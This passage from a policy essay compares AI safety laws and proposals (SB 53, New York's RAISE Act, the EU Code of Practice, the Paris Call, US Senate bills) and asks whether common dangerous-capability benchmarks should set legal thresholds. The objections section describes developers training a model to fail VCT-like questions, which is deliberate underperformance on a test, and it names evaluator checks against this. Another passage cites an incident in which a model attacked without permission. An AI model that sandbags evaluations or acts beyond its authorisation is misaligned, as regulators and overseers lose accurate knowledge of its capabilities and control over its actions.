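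GovAI also describes a problem that a shared trigger would only partly solve. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Anthropic would be at less of a disadvantage if rivals had to take the same measures at the same threshold. But it would still have to pay for the safeguards, so it would still benefit from a finding that its model was just below the threshold.

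### What the laws ask of measurement

None of the three main laws and codes names a benchmark or sets a common capability threshold.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force for developers that sign it |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, but they must normally be measurable |
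| What the developer must provide | A public framework and a summary of its risk assessments and their results | Disclosures, a public framework and reports of safety incidents | A framework and a report on each model, for the EU's AI Office |
| Named benchmark | None | None | None |

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve this purpose. The law doesn't specify which results the summary must include or how the company must run its tests, so two companies could both comply and still publish summaries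 that can't be compared.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. Leading models far outscore virologists on VCT, but the test covers only laboratory troubleshooting, so a high score doesn't establish that a model can give such assistance or that it poses the risk the law describes.

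SB 53 excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. VCT is somewhat relevant to this exclusion because SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. An internet-only comparison group in an uplift trial would be better evidence, since it shows what people manage to find. The exclusion doesn't apply to information available only from a competitor's model, so a company can't use it to argue that its model's answers are harmless because a competitor's model gives the same ones. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both allow some arguments of that kind.

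One practical reason the law decides which developers to cover by computing power and revenue instead of test scores is that a company can estimate its computing power before training, but not its model's score on TLO. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it. Benchmarks could still help the department check the definitions. If models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations began completing TLO, for example, that would be a good reason to lower the limit.

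New York's RAISE Act follows the California model closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and Davis Polk, a law firm, writes that it will require large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them. The main difference for measurement is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. California's legislature removed the attorney general's rulemaking authority from SB 53 before passing it. If New York's office can set rules for test reports, it could require details such as the token budget and answer format without a new statute.

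The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the AI Office a framework that meets its criteria (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

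The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for more measurement than SB 53 does. A company should normally divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The company chooses the tiers and the tests, but its evaluations must be at least state of the art. The code lists benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies among the possible methods.

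Benchmark scores can nevertheless change a company's duties under the code. The code generally requires evaluation by independent outsiders, but exempts a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks. Small differences in score could therefore determine whether outsiders test a model, and a change in test set-up alone reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on VCT. Because the code doesn't name the benchmarks, two companies could also claim the exemption using different tests.

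### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has written. Suppose one company promises to restrict any model that completes the TLO attack, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures" for models with advanced cyber capabilities. If both release an unrestricted model that completes the attack, only the first has clearly broken the law. The more precise company takes on more legal risk for the same conduct, which gives every company a reason to write vaguely.

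Many frameworks were already vague. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more suitable for companies' internal work than for holding companies to account, because outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept a commitment. They graded versions from before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so the individual scores are out of date.

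SB 53 also lets a developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is sensible when tests go out of date, but it also allows a company whose model is close to a threshold to rewrite that threshold.

The fines are small for the companies concerned. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the full duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer may worry more about publicity or losing a government customer than about the fine.

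Enforcement also depends on someone detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Shared benchmarks could help. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an independent score far below or above the developer's would give the attorney general a specific discrepancy to ask about. The discrepancy wouldn't prove a violation, because the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a different answer format or model version could explain the gap.

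### Outside testing in the Paris Call and in Congress

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. The Paris Call, signed on 9 November by nine countries' leaders and nine companies, has weaker terms. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A company that already decides for itself when to invite outside testers could sign this without changing anything.

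The Paris Call is more ambitious about sharing results. Its signatories agree to build a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and create a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools and stress-test results. If they do this, readers could see whether two VCT scores came from the same version of the test. But the declaration sets no deadline and names no benchmark or threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are not on the list of signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group where one of Anterola's co-authors works, told the press that the agreement lacks teeth.

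Proposals in the US Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles, which Roll Call describes in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

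| Proposal | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Failure to get a licence, which every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, though without binding federal safety standards |
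| Cantwell's principles | Government and third parties, continuously, against standards set by NIST | Not yet decided |

The draft SAFE AI Act would rely most heavily on measurement, because it would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Regulators would first have to choose a measure of growth, and their choice could greatly affect the result. Recently, Anthropic's models improved on a benchmark index at less than three times the earlier rate, while OpenAI's pretraining loss fell at seven times its earlier rate.

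Hashim and colleagues consider the delay in the SAFE AI Act its biggest problem, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Such a delay is also a good reason not to name a particular benchmark in a statute. CyberGym went from a top score of about 20% to saturation in roughly a year, so a law that named it could have been out of date before it took effect. Congress could instead require common testing and let a regulator choose and replace the tests.

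### Objections to a common test

When a dangerous-capability test has legal consequences, a company that wants lighter rules wants its model to score low. It could put little effort into elicitation, or train the model to fail questions that look like VCT's while leaving most of its virology knowledge intact. Training to the test, a common worry among critics of benchmarks, could then lower scores instead of raising them as it does in ordinary competition.

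A developer can deliberately lower a model's score without cheating. If it removes hazardous papers from the training data and the model can no longer help with hazardous work, the low score is accurate and the law has done some good. Evaluators can look for misleading reductions by using unpublished questions in a different format, and by briefly training a copy of the model to see whether the ability quickly returns. These checks require access to the model, so a law that relies on scores would also have to provide for that access. Unpublished questions make the test harder to game, but they also make it harder for outsiders to find its faults.

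A common minimum standard might also become the most that companies do, if they treat it as all that anyone can reasonably ask. Anterola and colleagues reply that any company could keep stricter thresholds. That is true, but competition could discourage it, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors may weaken their standards together. But many companies have not even adopted practices that their peers have shown to be feasible. A company that combined the best practice from each of the 12 frameworks would score 54% on Stelling's criteria, three times the median. A minimum standard would mainly affect the weaker companies, so it could raise the general standard even if the strongest companies did not improve.

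The danger of a ceiling is greater when a federal law overrides stricter state ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have overridden such laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models. None of the three December bills would override stricter state laws, so New York could still require more testing than the federal government does.

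A number that is easy to cite may seem more certain than it is. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on VCT. OpenAI's o3 would have exceeded that threshold in OpenAI's own test, at 59%, but not in SecureBio's, at 44%. A regulator could prevent such a discrepancy by specifying the format, the version and the number of runs. Sampling error would remain, so the threshold is safer as a trigger for further testing than as proof that a model is dangerous. A false alarm would then lead to a few more tests instead of blocking a release.

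Published scores could help attackers choose the best model for their purposes. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't later withdraw them or add safeguards to existing copies. But defenders need the same information, and attackers can learn a good deal by trying the models themselves. SB 53 offers a partial solution by letting developers redact details to protect public safety. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as safety allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A similar rule for benchmarks could require companies to publish the overall score, settings and margin of error, while keeping the questions and the results for individual dangerous tasks confidential.

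A fixed set of tests can also miss a new kind of threat. Most companies in Stelling's study scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and a legal requirement to run VCT and TLO might shift more of their effort to the dangers those tests measure. The Hugging Face break-in was a threat of this kind, since benchmarks of hacking skill don't measure whether a model will attack without permission. Common benchmarks therefore need to be combined with open-ended testing by people looking for problems that nobody has listed. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested to Roll Call that weapons tests need national security expertise, while outside firms may be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

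### Developers' judgement or a common standard of evidence

The main alternative to common thresholds is to let each developer decide how to assess its own models and have the government check its work. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. They argue that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which should help lawmakers write better rules later.

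Anthropic found that tests it had fixed in advance soon became outdated, which supports the case for flexibility. Developers also release their models in different ways, so two models with the same TLO score may need different safeguards.

But flexibility works only if someone can check the result. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about verification applies directly to the "verify" half of "trust but verify". If every company chooses its own tests and reporting methods, a government that wants to verify their claims must learn a new system for each company.

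In its RSP, Anthropic favours governance by third parties with harmonised standards of evidence, which falls between common thresholds and company discretion. Developers would have to make a strong argument that their models don't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and people outside the company would judge every developer's argument by the same standards. Those standards might require developers to test a helpful-only model and to report the token budget, the margin of error and what result would have changed their conclusion, but they wouldn't have to set a pass mark. This approach would suit decisions about novel biological weapons, which depend on expert panels and trials that no benchmark can replace.

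The proposal follows from Anthropic's reason for weakening its own commitments, which was that one company can't control the risk if others carry on. GovAI thinks the same reasoning should lead Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation, and judged in early 2026 that the company was doing less than its argument called for. SecurityWeek quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making a similar appeal to G7 leaders for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing". Both companies would strongly influence any standard written soon, because they have the most experience with the tests. That is a reason to have independent evaluators and smaller developers help write it.

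A standard of evidence also needs people to apply it. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them, and that until then the company would be "grading its own homework". The government may now create demand for such reviewers. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors don't agree on common tests and reporting rules, their verdicts on different companies will be as hard to compare as the companies' own assessments.
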